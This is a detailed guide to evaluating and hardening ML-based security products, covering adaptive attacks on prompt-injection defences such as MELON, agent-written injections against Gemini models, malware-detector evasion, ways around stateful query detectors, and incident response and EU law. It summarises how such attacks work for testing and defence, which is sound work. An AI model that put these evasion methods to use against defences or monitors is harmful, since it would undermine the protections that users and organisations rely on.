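The tester starts by listing what the defence relies on, then looks for a way to make each of those things fail. For example, MELON, one of the 12 defences, relies on comparing two runs of the language model, one with the user's request and one with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from text planted in the material.

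MELON relies on planted text having the same effect in both runs. A search for attack text still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run. When the attacker did know, the search found text whose instructions applied only if the model was doing more than summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The list for a hardened email filter might look like this:

| What the defence relies on | How the tester removes it |
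|---|---|
| Attackers don't know the model's parameters | Give the testers the parameters |
| Attackers see few verdicts | Allow unlimited scans on a private copy |
| Training covered the changes attackers make | Use changes that the training left out |
| A second model flags altered files | Search for files that pass both models |
| Random choices disrupt the search | Average the results of many scans |

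It helps to remove each condition the defence may rely on separately before removing them all together. For instance, if attacks succeed much more often once the testers have the model's parameters, the protection depends on secrecy.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the attack simple. A complicated defence often depends on only one or two of its parts, and an attack aimed at those is easier to build and to fix when it fails. They also found that many evaluations used attacks that optimised the wrong score. An attack can reach the highest possible score and still fail if a higher score doesn't make the model more likely to misclassify the input.

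The next step is to increase the attacker's effort until the success rate stops rising. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, did this at Google DeepMind by having teams of AI agents write prompt injections in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all the attacks written by smaller Gemini models. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks itself, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the limit of 320.

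A team that had used only the smaller models would have reported an almost perfect defence. The 34% success rate may itself be too low, because it was still rising when the queries ran out. But the figure doesn't estimate the risk to Google's products, because the researchers had switched off the separate filters that protect those products, and the planted instructions were for harmless actions, which a model is less likely to refuse.

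A tester can also widen, step by step, the range of changes the attacker can make, as *REPLICANT* did with its pieces of harmless code, to see how quickly the protection weakens.

### When the attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is broken. The tester can run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model, where it ought to succeed. Athalye and colleagues list further signs of a broken attack:

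- a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one
- an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step
- random changes succeed where guided ones fail
- allowing larger changes doesn't increase success
- the attack still fails with no limit on the changes

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending against prompt injection, reports a failed attack well. The paper describes trying an existing adaptive attack, which never received any reward against most combinations of model and defence and so could not learn. It says that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and it claims protection only against fixed attacks.

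### What a missing limit means

An Android malware defence called PAD-SMA combines an adversarially trained detector with a second model that flags altered apps. In its original evaluation, 15 attacks each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, built a new attack that succeeded against it 94.56% of the time.

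Both figures come from tests that set no limit on how many features the attacker could change, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The 94.56% doesn't show that evasion is easy, though, because the attack could rewrite much of an app's feature list, and the researchers didn't turn the altered lists back into working malware.

The results with a limit are more useful. The table compares PAD-SMA with AT-MaxMA, a detector that uses adversarial training alone.

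| Features the attacker may change | Success against PAD-SMA | Success against AT-MaxMA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 36.34% | 23.32% |
| Up to 50 | 89.79% | 65.17% |
| No limit | 94.56% | 96.62% |

PAD-SMA looks slightly better without a limit but clearly worse with one, so a buyer who saw only the last row would probably choose the wrong product.

The original success rate of 16.55% should have looked suspicious for an attack with no limit on its changes. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so a working attack should always succeed. Malware has to keep some of its features, so the maximum may be below 100%, but 16.55% is still very low. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned two existing attacks to the defence and improved how the results were rounded to valid features. Those attacks then reached almost 80%, so most of the apparent protection had come from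 weak testing.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence mattered even more. The new attack succeeded only 3.32% of the time when it did not account for the second model. PAD-SMA also flagged 10.43% of harmless apps, far more than would be acceptable in an email filter.

### Testing in time order

A detector in use has to classify files created after its training ended. Many published tests instead mix files from all periods and split them at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split usually puts members of each family in both sets. The detector is then tested on programs similar to those it was trained on, which are easier to recognise than a new family.

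*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) described this problem using 129,000 Android apps. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Test | Drebin (linear model) | DeepDrebin (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
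| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The fall is larger than it would be for a regularly updated product, because these detectors went four years without retraining. A tester should copy the product's real retraining schedule. If the vendor retrains monthly, the tester should test each month's model on the following month's files.

Kan and colleagues add two rules. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, or the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, because that share affects the F1 score. A detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of harmless files has an F1 score of 0.77 when 10% of the test files are malicious and 0.94 when 90% are.

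A test of a defence should combine time-ordered data with adaptive attacks. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. Each of five attackers added up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The attackers ranged from one who chose the pieces blindly to one with full knowledge of the model.

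None of the attackers evaded MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' monotonic detector, whose score cannot fall when an attacker adds something to an app. The white-box attacker evaded a version without that guarantee 96.5% of the time. The guarantee lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 0.48 to 0.38, and it covers only additions. The researchers say they did not test attacks that remove or disguise malicious features.

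Another monotonic detector in the study also had an evasion rate of zero, but its F1 score was only 0.13. Evasion rates count only malware the detector caught before the attack, so a detector that catches very little can still have a rate of zero.

### How many attempts a test needs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

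p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a defence stops all 300 attempts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A defence with a true failure rate of 1% would pass a 300-attempt test with no failures about one time in 20.

| Attempts, with no successes | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the attack's success rate to about 1.6%. To show that a liveness check accepts fewer than 7% of forgeries, a tester needs 42 attempts with no successes, or 66 with one. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a tester needs about 3,000 harmless files with no false alarms to show a rate below 0.1%.

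Attempts are rarely independent, because many share a malware family, a person or a voice generator. The small liveness test described earlier used 150 forgeries from six people. If all 150 had failed independently, the true success rate could be up to 2%. But if all forgeries of the same person succeed or fail together, the test has only six independent results, and the upper limit is 39%.

The truth usually lies in between. A rough correction is:

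effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between two results for the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the 150 forgeries count as only about 26 independent ones, and the limit is 11%. Adding people therefore improves the test more than adding forgeries of the same people.

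Attackers also learn from their successes. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack a copy of itself. It succeeded in 9% of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies, and in 39% when it could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios.

A very large test can be weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on a model's output leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the true leak rate would be below 0.02%. But one adaptive program generated them all, building each round on the last, so they were not independent. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker with a different approach might do better.

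### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can ask the following about any claim that a product resists attacks:

- What did the attackers know about this version of the defence?
- How many queries and how much time did they have, and was success still rising when they stopped?
- What could they change, and did anyone check that the altered files still worked?
- How many attempts did they make, and across how many malware families or people?
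- Were the test samples newer than the training data?
- What was the false-alarm rate at the same threshold?

A certificate answers these questions only for the version and attacks it covers.

If the vendor ran several attacks, the buyer should ask how many files got through with at least one of them, because a real attacker can try more than one. If two attacks each succeed on 20 of the same 100 files, and no file gets through with both, the combined rate is 40%.

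To compare products fairly, a test must attack each one with the same starting files. Suppose one filter catches 100 malicious files and an attack gets 20 of them through, while another catches only the 50 that are easiest to detect and the attack gets 5 through. The second has the lower evasion rate, 10% against 20%, but it stops only 45 files while the first stops 80. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this by attacking only files that every detector catches when all are set to the same false-alarm rate. A buyer also needs each product's ordinary detection rate.

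An honest report of a test on the email filter might read as follows, with invented figures. In October 2026, two testers spent 15 working days attacking version 7.2. They had the model's parameters and unlimited scans on a private copy, and could make any change that left the malware working. They started with 300 malicious files from 60 families, all newer than the training data. The filter caught all 300 when they were unmodified. The testers got working versions of 24 files (8%) past the filter, and no more after day 12. At the same threshold, the filter blocked 200 of 200,000 harmless attachments (0.1%).

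If the files were independent, the true success rate for this attack would probably be between 5% and 12%. The range would be wider if files from the same family tended to get through together. The test date matters because the vendor may retrain the model the following month, and attackers may get better tools. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks when it was also the attacker, but only 34% when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

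## Designing the product for a model that can be fooled

In the example report above, the email filter still let through 8% of the altered files. Since some attacks will succeed, the rest of the product has to limit what an attacker gains from a wrong verdict.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check examines every file that the first one passes. The share of attacks that beats both is:

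missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that get past the first check also get past the second, 5% get past both. A company that receives 1,000 malicious attachments a day would let through 10 in the first case and 50 in the second.

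With that overlap, halving the first check's misses would cut the 50 files to 25. Replacing the second check with one that misses only a fifth of the files that get past the first would cut them to 20, even if the new check were no better on ordinary malware. Engineers should therefore look for a second check that uses different evidence. Two models that read the same bytes and were trained on the same labels will probably share many mistakes, while a static scan and a record of what the program does when run should share fewer.

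Extra checks also add false alarms. If either check can block a file, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the company could have up to 1,998 false alarms a day instead of 999. Some products limit the increase, and save computing time, by running the second check only on files that the first model classifies with low confidence. But a malicious file that the first model classifies as harmless with high confidence then skips the second check, so at least one separate check should examine every file.

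### When the model gives no answer

Some malware contains text meant to make an LLM analyst refuse to answer, and an attacker can cause a timeout or hide code in a part of the file that the model never reads. A product that approves a file whenever the model reports no problem will let such malware through. A missing or partial answer should lead to further checks, never to approval.

| What happens | What the product does next |
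|---|---|
| The LLM analyst refuses or gives an unusable answer | Holds the file and runs it in an isolated environment |
| A scan times out | Holds the file and repeats the scan with more time |
| The model reads only part of a file | Scans the rest, or treats the file as unscanned |
| The file has a password | Holds it until a scanner can open it |
| A phone cannot prove that its software is unmodified | Asks for other evidence that is at least as strong |
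| Two checks disagree | Applies the stricter verdict until someone reviews it |

To apply these rules, the product has to record which components read each file, how much of it they read and whether they finished.

If 0.5% of the company's million daily attachments get no answer, the product holds 5,000 files a day, and analysts would need more than 400 hours to check them at five minutes each. Most of the further checks therefore have to be automatic. For instance, the product could convert a document into a plain copy that cannot run code and deliver that instead. If automatic steps settle 98% of the held files, analysts have 100 left, or about eight hours of work. Attackers may also send files that cause timeouts to fill the queue, so engineers should test how the product behaves when the queue is full.

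### Decisions the model should not make alone

A product can safely use a model's verdict to add a restriction, such as holding a file or asking for another check. Using the verdict to remove a restriction is riskier, because the attacker wants it removed. A face match alone should not release a large payment, and an LLM analyst's verdict alone should not close an alert.

A bank can make new accounts worth less to criminals by keeping payment limits low in the first weeks. In the earlier selfie example, a fraud group opened about 12 accounts worth $500 each and made a profit of nearly $2,900. If the limits cut the value of each account to $250, the group would lose about $60, even though the face model would be just as easy to fool. The limits also inconvenience genuine new customers, so the bank has to decide how much risk it accepts. Vassilev and colleagues give no general figure for acceptable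 risk, because it depends on the organisation and the use.

The LLM analyst can sort the alert queue and draft summaries. Before the product closes an alert, ordinary software should confirm the explanation against a record the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's list of approved maintenance work. If no such record exists, a person should decide whether to close the alert.

Some teams instead let the model close alerts, then re-read a sample of the closed ones themselves. If they re-read 5%, they have a 5% chance of catching any single wrong closure and a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten. This is a good way to estimate the model's error rate but gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one alert closed.

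### Limits on probing

An attacker who can try repeatedly will learn what the model accepts. If a bank caps attempts only per identity, a fraud group gets a new allowance with each stolen identity, so the bank should also count failures by device, by network and in total.

Suppose the bank's app normally rejects 500 selfies a day. If the group makes its 600 tries in one day and its forgery succeeds 2% of the time, rejections more than double. If it spreads the tries over 60 days, it adds about ten rejections a day, which nobody would notice in the total. Caps can also hurt customers, because an attacker can lock someone out by failing on purpose, so reaching the cap should lead to a stronger check rather than a closed account.

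Coarse feedback means telling the user as little as possible about the decision. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that rounding a score or adding noise to it makes it less useful to an attacker. Attacks that use only the final verdict still work, though some need tens of thousands of very similar queries. Coarse feedback also makes the product harder for genuine users, since a customer who isn't told to move into better light may fail again.

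None of these limits affect an attacker who tests on a private copy or builds a substitute model. A vendor can reduce the risk from private copies by checking who buys licences and investigating any licence used to scan long series of nearly identical files.

### Detecting related queries, and getting around it

Defenders can look for the many similar queries that these attacks need. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. The detector converts each new query into a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the service bans the account.

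An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, using short fingerprints that software can look up quickly, and rejects any close match. None of the standard attacks tested against it succeeded.

Attackers can learn from the rejections. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an adaptive attack that first sends queries at various distances from one another and records which ones the service rejects. This reveals roughly how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. The attack then keeps its queries just far enough apart and replaces any that the service still rejects.

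At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against each of four defences of this kind, three for images and one for malware. The success rate of one attack on a model protected by Blacklight rose from 0% to 99%, and the attack needed about 1,500 queries instead of about 900 without the defence. The extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 at typical prices for online services. Even the standard attacks worked against the defence that bans accounts if the attacker had between 2 and 21 accounts. The attack in the malware test changed numbers in a grid made from a program's bytes, so the test doesn't show that working malware would succeed as often.

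Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the share of ordinary images it wrongly rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. They also considered answering suspected attackers at random, but a random answer of "harmless" could be the one the attacker wants.

Newer detectors look for more than similarity between queries. *MalProtect* (2023) is designed for malware detection models. At worst, an attack evaded the models it protected about 18% of the time, while the same attack usually evaded models with earlier defences at least 60% of the time. *MalProtect* appeared a month before the attack by Feng and colleagues, so it probably wasn't tested against that attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues for examining whole sequences of queries, because harmless queries can resemble one another by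 chance.

Lee and colleagues use the order of similar queries to tell attacks from harmless traffic. An attacker uses the model's answer to each query to choose the next change, whereas frames from a security camera look alike but don't depend on the model's answers. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries, using a secret random element so that attackers can't predict which parts it compares. It then looks for this dependence in the model's scores. It caught all the attack sequences in their main test and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. They report that it also withstood the 2023 attack.

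They designed the detector after that attack was public, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a new one. A 6% false-alarm rate is also too high for automatic bans. A vendor could still use such a detector to choose accounts for an analyst to examine, without sending the rejections that attackers learn from.

### Replacing a guess with a signature

The product doesn't need a model for every decision. A digital signature is either valid or not, and imitating someone's face, voice or typing doesn't help an attacker forge one.

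When a customer uses a passkey to log in, their device holds a private key and the bank stores only the matching public key. At login the bank sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the website. A phishing page has the wrong address, so the bank rejects any signature the page obtains. An attacker can't reuse a recorded login either, because the next login will use a different number.

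Stolen session cookies need a separate remedy because they let an attacker skip the login. With a device-bound session, the cookie expires quickly, and the browser can renew it only by signing with a key that stays in the device's hardware. A cookie bought from a criminal market therefore soon stops working. But malware still running on the customer's computer can use the session from there. For large payments, the bank can ask the customer to confirm the recipient and amount on a second device, which signs those details.

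Signed identity credentials do the same for documents. A government or bank signs a statement about a person, such as their name or date of birth, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature. Many passports already have a chip with a signed copy of the photo. Checking that signature is far more reliable than having a model judge a picture of the passport, although the product still has to match the photo to the applicant's face. If the credential is tied to a key on the holder's phone, the service may not need a picture of their face.

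In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez, Verifyo's marketing head, argues that deepfakes become irrelevant once a service relies on signed credentials instead of video. That is true when the service checks the signature, but the issuer still had to establish who the person was before signing, perhaps with a selfie.

Old keys can undermine all of this. In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA, which are a reason to replace any such keys. The weaknesses do not break passkeys or credentials that use current algorithms and key lengths.

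Digital signatures are less useful for detecting malware. A valid signature shows which key signed a program, but the program may still be malicious, and criminals sometimes steal signing keys.

### Enrolment and account recovery

A passkey proves that the key used at login is the one registered earlier, but not that the right person registered it. An impostor who passes the selfie check at account opening can therefore create a valid passkey.

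Account recovery is exposed for the same reason. The bank needs some way to let customers back in when they lose their phones. Suppose it adopts passkeys but lets customers replace a lost one by taking a selfie. The fraud group from the selfie example, with the same forgery and number of tries, can still expect to take over about 12 accounts by attacking the recovery page instead of the login page. Attackers can also get in through the help desk if its staff reset accounts for any caller who sounds convincing.

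The bank can ask customers to register a second passkey or a security key in advance, so that few need the weaker recovery route. For the others, it can wait a few days before restoring full access, send warnings to every device and address already on the account, and keep payment limits low for a while. The delay gives the real owner time to object, though it is hard on a customer who urgently needs money. If a phone maker copies passkeys between devices, someone who takes over the customer's account with that company may be able to obtain them, so that account needs protection too.

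### Responding to a bypass

If the antivirus product on an employee's computer stops an attachment that the email filter delivered, a company that simply deletes the file learns nothing about how it got through. Such disagreements between layers are among the best ways to spot a bypass, along with reports from staff and files that the current model and a frozen older one classify differently.

The response team should first preserve the original file and email, the score, the threshold, the model version and the record of which components ran. For an LLM analyst, it should also keep the full prompt and answer, because the same input may produce a different answer next time. For a face or voice check, the team needs the original media and device data, with strict limits on access and storage time.

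A narrow rule that blocks the file and its close copies can then go live within minutes. The attacker will probably change the file, so the team should also search for earlier victims. An exact search will miss altered copies, so the team should look for parts the attacker may have reused, such as the sender's servers, the planted text or the code that makes the final connection. In a bank, the reused part might be a device, or the same room behind several faces. The search should go back at least to the release of the model version the attack fooled, and further if older versions also fail on the sample.

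Going back to an earlier model makes sense if an update introduced the weakness or if the team suspects poisoning. The team should first check whether the old version catches the samples. Even if it does, it may miss newer malware. If the old model would miss 20 more ordinary malicious files a day and the bypass lets through five, the narrow rule is the better temporary measure.

Retraining can cause a second incident. The fooled model may have labelled other files from the same attacker as harmless, and those labels may already be in the training data. The team should set aside everything the suspect sources have sent since the first known sample, retrain from a copy of the data made before that sample arrived, and have people label the important files. The team also should not simply add every bypass sample to the training data as malware, because an attacker may have filled the samples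 with harmless code, hoping the next model will block legitimate software.

Before release, the tester should try the original samples, fresh variants and an adaptive attack against the new model. The tester should also repeat the ordinary detection and false-alarm tests, then send the samples through the whole product. If the new model stops the original file but not a slightly altered one, the team has only built another narrow rule.

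### Legal duties in the European Union

A vendor may have to report the incident while it is still investigating. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products with digital elements. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists an early warning due within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

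The reporting period starts when the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain of what happened, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act's list of "important" products, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III IMPORTANT PRODUCTS WITH DIGITAL ELEMENTS* (2024), includes anti-malware software, biometric readers and systems that collect security alerts. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so an email filter sold only as an online service may not be covered.

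It is less clear when evasion counts as an exploited vulnerability. The Act's definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat could exploit, which could include a repeatable way past a model. One new malicious file that a detector misses probably doesn't count. A vendor should settle its policy in advance, because 24 hours leaves little time to decide.

The EU AI Act deals with attacks on models more directly, but it applies to fewer security products. *Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, they must address the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data. Where appropriate,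 they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

Most of the products discussed here are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists face and voice logins to a bank as outside the category, because they only confirm a claimed identity. The selfie check at account opening appears to fall outside it for the same reason. A system that identifies people in camera footage without their participation is high-risk, as is one that infers callers' emotions from their voices. If a bank added emotion detection to its voice check, Article 15 could therefore apply to that part. For power grids and similar infrastructure, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes software that only monitors networks for cyberattacks from the high-risk category.

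Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and are not strictly binding. The exclusion for identity verification is firmer because it appears in the Act's own recitals.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
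|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as remote biometric identification |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining parts of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI safety components in products that other EU safety laws regulate |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

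Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as its EU declaration of conformity covers them.

Article 15 does not define what level of robustness is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the article's provisions that future standards will have to address. Until those standards exist, a buyer who wants a particular limit on successful attacks has to write it into the contract, along with the test for measuring it.
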